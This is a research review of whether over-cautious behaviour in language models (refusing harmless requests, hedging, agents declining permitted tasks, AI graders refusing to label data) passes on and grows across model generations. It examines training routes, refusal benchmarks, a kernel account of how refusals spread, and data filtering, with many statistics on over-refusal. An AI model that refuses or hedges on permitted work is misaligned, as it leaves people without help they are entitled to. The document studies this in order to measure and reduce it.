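# Whether over-cautious AI outputs compound across model generations

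## How one model's outputs reach the next model's training

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. Developers make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude by training a model on an enormous body of writing, then training it further to answer requests and to decline some of them. Earlier models now supply a good deal of the material for both steps by writing example replies, sorting documents and grading drafts, so a habit such as excess caution can in principle pass from one model to the next. A generation is one model in a sequence where earlier models' outputs or judgements help train later ones.

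Caution takes several forms. A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, such as writing a letter to frighten an elderly neighbour into selling her house. An over-refusal, which papers also call false refusal or exaggerated safety, is a refusal of a harmless request. For example, a gardener asks what will kill the slugs on her lettuces, and the model replies that it cannot help with hurting animals. Hedging, which is harder to define, is answering with warnings, apologies or vagueness that make the answer less useful. For example, a cook who asks how long boiled rice keeps in the fridge gets an apology and a paragraph on food poisoning, with the number of days near the end.

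### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has had little training as an assistant. Olmo 3 is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI released its data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards maths, code and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents.

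Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model to imitate example replies to prompts. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, which has 7 billion weights, this stage used about 2.27 million prompts.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses one such method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply is scored, and training shifts the model towards the replies that scored well. A simple rule can score a maths answer, but scoring replies in open-ended chat requires a judge.

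Training recipes differ a good deal. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models stage by stage. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a separate alignment stage, while one branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. A route by which one model's outputs reach the next model's training may therefore exist in one developer's recipe but not in another's.

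### Five routes from one model to the next

1. Text on the web. People post what chatbots write, and developers later collect it for pre-training. Nobody has to intend this. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, expect the growing volume of such text to shape future models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how present model behaviour might carry over into future models, adds a variant: a model could also pick up what people write about Claude or ChatGPT and act the part.

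2. Synthetic fine-tuning data. A developer collects replies from a teacher model and trains a student to imitate them, a process known as distillation. In Olmo 3's reasoning model the teacher for the safety prompts was DeepSeek R1. There are about 90,000 of these prompts in the smaller model's SFT mix, roughly 4 per cent of the total, and R1's way of declining is the example the student copies. Synthetic text goes in earlier too. OLMo 2 Instruct, a direct predecessor, wrote question-and-answer tasks for Olmo 3's long-document stage.

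3. Filters. A model can help decide which texts or prompts stay in the training set, without writing a word of it. What the filter removes, the student never meets. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, tried Claude 3 Opus as a moderator to separate safe prompts from harmful ones and dropped it because its judgements were too conservative. They were building a test, but the same moderator in a training pipeline would discard harmless material near the line.

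4. Rewards and AI judges. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, reads each open-ended chat reply and gives it a score between 0 and 1. If the judge has a taste for caution, cautious replies earn more.

5. Models that decline to produce data. Cui and colleagues needed harmful prompts as raw material, found that safety-aligned models such as GPT-4 could not supply them, and turned to Mixtral, an open model with fewer restrictions. Labelling runs into the same trouble. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models that had to rate the offensiveness of text while playing an assigned persona wrongly refused 14.68 per cent of the time on average, against 1.37 per cent on a task about logical inference. The gaps fall mostly where the material is sensitive.

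Olmo 3's documentation shows that earlier models contribute to nearly every stage of training, but not that the data passes on their caution. Still, little in the published recipe would prevent that. Ettinger and colleagues list heuristic filters for unclear licences, incomplete reasoning, factual or coding errors, mentions of other developers, repetition, and Chinese text or political values, but none for refusals.

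The effect of training on another model's outputs also depends on the stage at which they are used. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on replies from Qwen3 32B lowered an Olmo 3 checkpoint's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired each reply with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO on the same checkpoint, the score rose to 72.9. DPO trains a model on the difference between the two replies in a pair. A warning that appears in both should therefore have very little effect, while a refusal in only one should push the model towards or away from refusing, depending on which reply is preferred. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, maths, code and reasoning, so extending the result to refusals is an inference.

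### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts a model refuses. It is nearly useless without the share of harmful prompts refused, because a model that complies with everything scores zero. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested a small Mistral model without safety instructions. The model fully refused under 1 per cent of safe prompts, but only 23.5 per cent of unsafe ones.

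Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. So if a later generation over-refuses more than its predecessor, the next step is to compare their refusal rates on harmful requests. If both rates have risen, the model may just have become quicker to refuse, but if only the harmless rate has risen, it has become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

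XSTest and OR-Bench are the two standard sets of prompts. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 clearly safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types, using vocabulary that resembles that of unsafe requests. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent verbs applied to harmless targets such as weeds, questions about grim historical events, and questions about the private details of fictional characters. The team then made unsafe counterparts by changing the safe prompts as little as possible, so that killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes killing a person. In the four types about discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones, so there are only 200 unsafe prompts.

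Writing test prompts by hand does not scale, and by 2024 Llama 3 70B could properly answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. OR-Bench automates the process in three steps. Mixtral first writes 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts for each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. It then rewrites each seed into five prompts that sound alarming but are meant to be benign. In the last step, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro decide by majority vote whether each rewrite is safe. If they reject a prompt, a Mistral model without safety moderation answers it, and the prompt is still included if the three models judge the answer safe. The result is 80,000 prompts, with a harder subset of about 1,000 and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

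The voting lets some harmful prompts through. Cui and colleagues estimate that the moderators wrongly reject 4 per cent of safe prompts and wrongly accept 16 per cent of toxic ones. If 100 in every 1,000 rewrites were toxic, 16 toxic prompts would pass along with 864 safe ones, and a tolerable 1.8 per cent of the benchmark would deserve refusal. The hard subset is a bigger problem for comparing generations, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models of the day had refused. Those models were bound to score badly on it, and part of any later improvement comes from that selection.

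The measured refusal rate also depends on the grader. Röttger and colleagues sorted replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which mixes the two, as when a reply first refuses and then answers. By this count, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6 per cent of the safe prompts. For the same replies, a program that searched for phrases like "I cannot" put the figure at 48.4 per cent, and GPT-4 put it at 36 per cent. The ranking of models stayed the same across graders, but a trend pieced together from studies with different graders could be an artefact of the grading.

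AI graders are cautious too. GPT-4 declined to classify 11 of the Mistral model's more dangerous replies. The problem has continued since GPT-4. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge in a check, and lost some of the 270 gradings for safety reasons.

Neither benchmark captures hedging well. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so the cook's answer about rice would pass. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary" and ask for finer definitions. A model could become vaguer over several generations without any change in its over-refusal rate.

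Both also consist mainly of single questions. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built 30 scenarios, such as an ethics seminar or a fantasy game, each with 20 prompts that are safe in that setting but often not outside it. DeepSeek R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9 per cent of their stand-alone safe prompts. Inside the scenarios, it fully complied with just over 60 per cent of prompts on average. The two sets of prompts differ, so this is a loose comparison, but the gap is large. Earlier refusals in a conversation can also lead to new ones. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), placing 20 example refusals ahead of ordinary tasks raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from zero to 14.8 per cent, while one Qwen3 model stayed below 1 per cent. This happens without any change to the weights, so it is separate from inheritance between generations.

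Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are the other blind spot. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of each task to vary how risky it looked and whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5 per cent of the routine-looking but forbidden tasks safely. It completed only 28.7 per cent of those that looked risky but were permitted. An agent may also fail for lack of skill, so the remaining 71.3 per cent is not an over-refusal rate. But another comparison in the paper suggests that caution can contribute a lot. The ordinary Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1 per cent of the risky-looking permitted tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2 per cent but was much less safe on the forbidden ones.

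### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of over-cautious models tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that safety tuning, meaning training on examples of which requests to decline and how, causes over-refusal in a single model. Researchers can test this by comparing the model before and after tuning. Röttger and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's safety examples mostly used words like "killing" in unsafe contexts, so the model learned to refuse prompts because of the words alone, but they could not check because the training data were not public. Even if they are right, we can't conclude anything about Llama 2's successors from this.

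A clean test of the further claim that a later model inherits the habit is to train one copy of a student on a cautious teacher's outputs and another on a less cautious teacher's, then compare their refusals. Forethought considers the objection that attitudes shouldn't carry over, since developers pick most synthetic data for its correct answers. In reply, it cites experiments in which a student picked up a teacher's intentions or sentiments even after filtering had removed the explicit instances. Forethought also expects easily noticed, well-defined behaviours to be fairly easy to undo, since developers can write training data against them. This expectation rests on argument rather than measurement, but it has some force here because flat refusals are very easy to notice, though hedging is much harder to spot.

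The remaining claim is that the habit grows with each generation, and only this would be compounding. If a first model refuses 10 per cent of harmless prompts and its next two successors also refuse 10 per cent, they have inherited the habit in full, but it has not compounded. Successor rates of 6 and then 4 per cent are still compatible with inheriting a habit that decays. Only a rising series, such as 10, 14 and 20 per cent, is amplification. Detecting it takes at least three models, because a single increase from teacher to student might never repeat. Roe and colleagues use a stricter test in their experiments, calling a trait amplified only if it scores at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model, on a 100-point scale, in the fourth round or later. Their seven traits include sycophancy and a mystical tone but not refusal.

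If over-caution rose across a series of commercial models, that would not show that it compounds. Developers change their safety-tuning data between releases, so each increase could come from the new data rather than from earlier models' outputs. Over-caution could also fall across releases even if models do inherit it, because developers may train it away.

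## How refusal examples spread to harmless requests

Safety-tuning data can make a model over-cautious even when every refusal in it is correct. A typical example pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal. Training on that example adjusts weights the model uses for every prompt, so it can also change how the model replies to harmless requests, such as a gardener's or a programmer's. Each experiment on this effect covers only one round of tuning, so none of them tests whether the over-caution carries over to later models.

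### From a harmful "kill" to a harmless one

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread with a formula from the study of learning dynamics, which describes how training on one example changes a model's predictions for another. Call the training prompt x, the reply that training teaches y, and any other prompt x′. After one small training step, the log-probability of giving reply y to prompt x′ changes by

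$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. To choose a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. G is the model's error on the training prompt, meaning the gap between the probabilities it gave and the reply it should have given. A converts changes in the scores for x′ into changes in log-probability. K, the kernel, links the two prompts:

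$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x') \, \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Here z(x) is the scores after prompt x, and ∇z(x) is how much each score would change if each weight θ changed slightly. The kernel measures how much the scores after the two prompts depend on the same weights. It is large if a weight change that makes "Sorry" more likely after one prompt also makes it more likely after the other. If the scores depend on different weights, the kernel is close to zero and training on one prompt hardly affects the other.

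Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the reply, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. This shortcut is sensible for flat refusals, which tend to open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but much less useful for hedging, where the warning may come at the end. As a further simplification, they treat the rise in refusal on x′ as roughly proportional to the kernel.

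Suppose a model can begin a reply only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and before tuning it begins with "Sorry" 10 per cent of the time on both "How do I kill my neighbour?" and "How do I kill a Python process?". Suppose also that one training step on the neighbour prompt, with a refusal as the target, raises the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by 0.9. The chance of a refusal on that prompt rises to 21 per cent. If the kernel between the two prompts is 0.8 times the kernel of the neighbour prompt with itself, the same step raises the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" by 0.72 on the Python prompt, and the chance of a refusal there rises to 19 per cent. For a question about how hurricanes form, with a relative kernel of 0.1, the chance would rise from 10 to 11 per cent.

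These made-up numbers illustrate how the effect builds. If the kernel stays the same during training, then when the model refuses the neighbour prompt 90 per cent of the time, it will refuse the Python prompt 79 per cent of the time and the hurricane question 15 per cent. The push towards refusal weakens once the model reliably refuses the harmful prompt, because the error G shrinks.

Lu and colleagues estimated real kernels using 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes from XSTest, plus 25 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and replies. The full kernel is too big to compute for a model with billions of weights, so they approximated it from the most likely tokens and some of the weights. The average kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes stayed high throughout safety tuning, so the constant kernel in the example is a reasonable assumption.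 However, this average measures the kernel's size but not its direction, so it shows that training on a harmful prompt changes the scores for a look-alike a lot, but not that it moves them towards refusal.

Learning to refuse harmful prompts seems to make models refuse harmless ones that resemble them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusals on three prompts. The probability rose and fell together for a question about "terminating" disliked people and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company. Even for a hurricane question, it reached about 10 per cent in the early and middle stages of training, though it moved only slightly in two larger models. Three prompts are very few, but compliance with harmless look-alikes also dropped sharply across XSTest as the model learned to refuse the harmful prompts.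 Over-refusal fell when Lu and colleagues trained models to separate the two kinds of prompt before safety tuning, which suggests that the similarity between them helps cause it.

Lu and colleagues trace the similarity to pre-training, but base models also seem able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned four base models on replies without their prompts. When the replies included refusals that explained a safety policy, the models refused unsafe queries nearly as often as models trained on prompt-reply pairs. Their fine-tuning data contained no harmful prompts, so similarity to such prompts can't be the whole explanation.

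More likely, pre-training teaches a model to roughly separate suspicious prompts from harmless ones, and safety tuning then makes it refuse the suspicious ones more readily. The separation may be very rough. Lu and colleagues grouped XSTest prompts into two clusters by their tuned models' internal activations, and the clusters matched the true labels at most 76 per cent of the time in any layer. But clustering without labels is a crude method, and a classifier trained on labelled examples might do better.

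### What happens as refusals are added

If refusals spread in this way, training on more of them should produce more over-refusal. In an early test, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. As few as 100 safety examples made replies less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial improvement. With 2,000, LLaMA 7B was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

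Standard benchmarks did not show this. The same model scored 77.16 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, without safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000. A developer who looked only at such scores would have concluded that the extra safety data did no harm.

With fifty prompts, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe replies, so one model was already learning from another, and not all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were clearly right. In one published example, it declines to compile a list of the worst insults. Some of the over-refusal could therefore be imitation of a cautious teacher, and the rest could have spread from correct refusals. The experiment can't separate the two. The distinction matters for a sequence of models because refusals that spread this way would make a student over-refuse even if its teacher didn't.

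Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on newer models, using 1,000 safety examples with refusals written by GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B refused 21 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B 27 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 34 per cent. Results varied even more between tests than between models. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts but 87 per cent of those in OKTest, another set of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

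Meta's developers saw a similar contrast at commercial scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports an experiment in which they tuned several variants with increasing amounts of safety data and counted false refusals on two sets of prompts. The rate rose with the amount of safety data on both sets. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, it was still only about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, with all the safety data included. *Llama 2* describes the rate as "much larger" on the borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones. The kernel account predicts this pattern, since refusals should spread furthest to the prompts most like the harmful ones. It also helps explain how a model that so rarely refused everyday requests could do so badly on XSTest.

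*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides a cleaner series. It tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples, and in one condition the replies in those examples refused without giving a reason. The table below shows the share of prompts the model complied with in that condition. Low figures are good for AdvBench, which is a set of harmful requests, and bad in the other two columns.

| Safety examples | AdvBench (harmful) | XSTest (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
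|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% | 44% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 32% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% | 26% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% | 20% |

The first 256 examples produced nearly all the safety benefit. The other 1,792 reduced compliance with harmful requests by two percentage points and compliance with XSTest's safe prompts by 32 points. This is a little surprising under the simple version of the kernel account, because the push toward refusal should fade once the model refuses the harmful prompts. One possible reason is that a model that refuses nearly every test prompt can still become more likely to refuse, and each new training prompt can leave some error to correct.

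The most extreme recent result comes from work on a narrow topic, political manipulation. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse such manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They generated political prompts for it to refuse, instructed the model itself to decline them, and used a separate classifier to check that it had. When it didn't refuse, they tried again with stronger instructions. This produced 40,401 pairs of prompts and refusals.

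After four passes through these pairs, the model refused 84.75 per cent of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47 per cent. The refusals also spread to other kinds of harmful requests, as a developer might want, and the model's average rate of unsafe replies on three general benchmarks of such requests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent. But it also refused 74 per cent of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, up from 2 per cent.

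The 74 per cent figure comes from one training run, but the effect is far too large to be an accident of that run. Two runs with different random seeds averaged 70 per cent after 12 passes. It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial training. The training data contained no harmless prompts, whereas safety prompts were only a small part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix. The policy was also unusually strict. One of the "harmful" prompts in the paper's test set is a request for an argument that the Australian Border Force enforced a refugee policy maliciously and deserves condemnation, which many people would consider ordinary political writing. Many harmless requests are similar to that one, so a model that learns to refuse it may refuse them too.

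The result is still relevant to repeated training because the model learned from its own refusals. One round was enough to produce severe over-refusal, even without a more cautious teacher. López-Ávila and colleagues did not use the resulting model to generate training data for another model, so their experiment doesn't show what a second round would do.

### Whether less data would solve it

The number of refusal examples does not alone determine how often a model refuses harmless requests. If a few hundred refusals make a model safe, developers could stop there, and Bianchi and colleagues' results and the AdvBench column in the table give this approach some support. But after only 256 bare refusals, Llama 3.1 8B failed to comply with about half of XSTest's safe prompts. Using fewer might help, but it would become harder to make the model safe. In the same experiment, training on the reasons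 for refusing without the refusal statement kept compliance with XSTest's safe prompts between 71 and 75 per cent at up to 1,024 examples.

The source of the safety data also matters, at least for safety. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on seven tasks, including maths and translation. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In some runs, they added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without safety examples, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to an average of 20.24 per cent of harmful prompts. Adding random examples from the Aegis dataset reduced this to 7.50 per cent, while adding the same number from BeaverTails raised it to 59.23 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails.

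They also compared prompts that a model already refused with prompts it had answered unsafely, using the same one-sentence refusal as the target for both. Training on the prompts it had answered reduced unsafe replies more. This fits the error term in the formula, since a prompt the model already refuses leaves little to correct.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of safety examples may matter more than the quantity. Their evidence is good for unsafe replies but weaker for over-refusal, which generally rose in their tests as safety improved. Well-chosen examples may let a developer use fewer refusals, but a refusal example that prevents more harmful replies may also make the model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

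By the same formula, training on harmless prompts with helpful answers should counteract the spread, because it makes helpful answers more likely on similar prompts. Ordinary instructions have little of this effect, however many there are, because a model rarely refuses them and training therefore has little error to correct. Harmless prompts that look dangerous should have a much larger effect. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that having too few such examples in their training data contributed to the exaggerated caution.

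López-Ávila and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. The harmless partner of the Border Force prompt asks what role the agency played in carrying out the 2020 refugee policy. Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind, with answers, cut over-refusal on held-out harmless partners from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent. Refusal of the harmful partners fell much less, from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent.

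In a longer training run with a similar set of harmless prompts, over-refusal on the political pairs fell from 53.0 to 4.6 per cent, but over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2 per cent. A model derived from DeepSeek R1 showed the same pattern. This is what one would expect if helpful answers spread mainly to similar prompts, and it means that developers can't fix over-refusal in general by fixing it on one subject.

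Over-refusal also depended on the answers paired with harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues first added about 5,000 general prompts with answers from an external dataset, then used almost identical prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B had written and a classifier had checked. After four passes, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2 per cent with the external answers and 5.2 per cent with the model's own. Both the source of the answers and the checking changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

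Either way, the harmless data reduced over-refusal but also made the model less safe in general. When that data used the model's own answers, over-refusal on XSTest averaged 3 per cent after 12 passes, and the model still refused 76 per cent of harmful political prompts. But 20.56 per cent of its replies on the general harm benchmarks were unsafe, compared with 26.26 per cent for the untuned model. Refusals were now largely confined to politics, and most of the wider safety benefit was lost.

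Training on a few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may not be enough to stop a model from refusing them. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 safe prompts to a training mix with 1,000 refusals, then tested the models on those same prompts. Compliance rose by only 2 to 8 percentage points, and the models still refused between 16 and 26 per cent of the safe prompts. On OR-Bench, compliance rose from 34 to 53 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, did not change for Llama 3 8B and fell slightly for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

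Meta applied the idea on a larger scale to Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers collected borderline prompts to teach helpful replies and used them alongside adversarial prompts in preference optimisation. When they tried different mixes of safety and helpfulness data, larger models were better at telling harmful prompts from borderline ones. Smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data and had more trouble combining safety with a low rate of false refusals. A developer who trains a smaller successor on the same safety data could therefore get more over-refusal.

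## What filtering removes from a model's range

Pre-training supplies nearly all the text a model is ever trained on, and developers choose what to filter from it before safety tuning begins. An over-cautious filter leaves gaps in the model's knowledge of harmless subjects as well as harmful ones, which is a different fault from refusing to answer. Studies of filtering mostly measure a model's knowledge or the toxicity of its writing, so they provide only indirect evidence about over-refusal.

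### How a filter decides what to drop

The simplest filter is a word list. C4, a widely used collection of English web pages from 2019, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. A classifier instead gives each document a score, and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold. Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, comes with advice to set the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, and it discarded 5 per cent of the data at a threshold of 0.9 and 39 per cent at 0.3.

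Even an accurate filter can remove more harmless text than harmful text, because harmful text is rare. Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 5,000 are harmful. The filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It therefore removes 4,750 harmful documents and 19,900 harmless ones, so four out of five discarded documents were fine. In general, if p is the share of documents that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags, then

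$$\text{harmful share of the discarded text} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

A filter mostly makes mistakes on harmless documents that resemble harmful ones, so losing 2 per cent of the harmless text matters more than a random loss of the same size, which would have little effect. If 20,000 of the harmless documents are on neighbouring subjects, such as the treatment of poisoning or the history of terrorism, and 15,000 of the filter's mistakes fall on them, the model loses three-quarters of the harmless documents on those subjects. Over-refusal is also most common on these subjects.

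*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with error rates on this scale. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their word list flags any document that contains at least two of its 6,178 technical terms. On a test set, the list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test documents were relevant, and such documents are surely much rarer on the web.

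The word list flagged 8.42 per cent of about 410 million documents in the real pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a small classifier to review the flagged documents. With its threshold at 0.5, the classifier marked only 0.94 per cent of all documents for removal, so it would have kept about eight of every nine that the list flagged. The classifier makes mistakes too, so this is only a rough guide to the list's errors. For their main experiments, the team deliberately over-filtered, either by using the list alone or by lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.0105.

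### What early filters removed, and what models lost

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a copy made without the word list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or under 8 per cent, but those documents held 21 per cent of the tokens. A single listed word excludes a page, so longer pages are more likely to be removed.

Much of the text the list removed was not the kind it was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the groups that were largely sexual held only 31 per cent of the documents. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list also removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. A program trained on tweets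 assigned the dialect labels, so individual labels are unreliable, but the gap is very wide.

Dodge and colleagues examined only the text, but they expected models trained on it to do badly with writing by and about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reported related evidence in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic in four ways, all after pre-training. One method used a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote. As measured by perplexity, this made the model 2.1 times worse at predicting harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Human raters also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when continuing tweets in African American English.

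Xu and colleagues blame the labels used to train the classifiers. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. Their experiment doesn't test a pre-training filter, but a filter built from the same labels would probably make the same mistakes. Changing the subject is also closer to hedging than to refusal.

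Longpre and colleagues tested pre-training filters on models with 1.5 billion weights. With the toxicity threshold at 0.3, the average score on question-answering tasks fell by 2.7 per cent compared with no filtering. With a threshold of 0.95, which removed only 2 per cent of the data, it didn't fall. Some of the loss may come from training on less data. But a filter for low-quality text discarded 27 per cent of the data and raised the average by 1.2 per cent, while a toxicity filter that discarded 24 per cent lowered it by 2 per cent. The kind of text removed seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Books scored high for both quality and toxicity, so a toxicity filter may remove high-quality text.

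Heavy toxicity filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on that task before testing it. The models that recognised it best came from the opposite filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. This matters for over-refusal because a model that can't distinguish abuse from rough but harmless language will be bad at choosing when to decline. It could decline too often or too rarely, though, and the experiment did not measure refusals.

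### Losing knowledge without losing willingness

These models are small and old, but developers still filter pre-training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a recent model's pre-training text, with filters for individual harms to follow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for models of biological sequences. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

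More recent experiments suggest that a narrow filter can remove a model's knowledge of a subject with little loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came in a final stage with more scientific text. The table shows accuracy on general tests and on questions about dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

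| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Dangerous biology | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | List, then classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

All three filtered models dropped to about the level of guessing on this test of dangerous biology, but stayed well above it on a multiple-choice version. None lost more than about half a point on the general average. That is a good result, but broad averages are a poor way to look for false positives because, as the worked example shows, a model could lose most of a small neighbouring subject with little effect on its score. Rathi and Radford (2026) found a small loss of this kind in *Shaping capabilities with token-level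 data filtering*. When they filtered out medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material, their models did slightly worse on biology but no worse on more distant subjects.

Filtering removed knowledge from the models without making them refuse to answer. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by giving their models a passage that contained the answer to each question. The filtered models then did well, but models that had gone through circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material, still tended to fail.

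Rathi and Radford's filtered models made up answers to medical questions instead of declining them. One began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". XSTest's scoring would count answers like this as full compliance. A grader may also make the reverse mistake, recording over-refusal when a later model declines a question because its training data didn't cover the answer.

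### How filtering changes later safety tuning

A filter that removes only text on a subject doesn't add examples of refusal to a model's training data. It could still affect refusals by changing what the model learns from safety tuning. Three papers from 2025 seem to disagree about whether filtering helps at that stage.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to pre-training data made models more toxic without intervention. But a model whose pre-training data was 10 per cent toxic responded better to later detoxification, whether by prompting or by steering its internal activations. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite harmful text so that it explains the risks, instead of discarding it, which produced a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both papers found that safety-tuned models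 were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies if they had been trained on filtered rather than unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, found that filtering made dangerous knowledge hard to restore, even with 300 million tokens of further training on the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference depends on what each filter was meant to prevent. Technical facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. Being insulting or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model can pick up these tendencies from many kinds of text, and it may need to see bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. This explanation fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models were worse at spotting toxicity.

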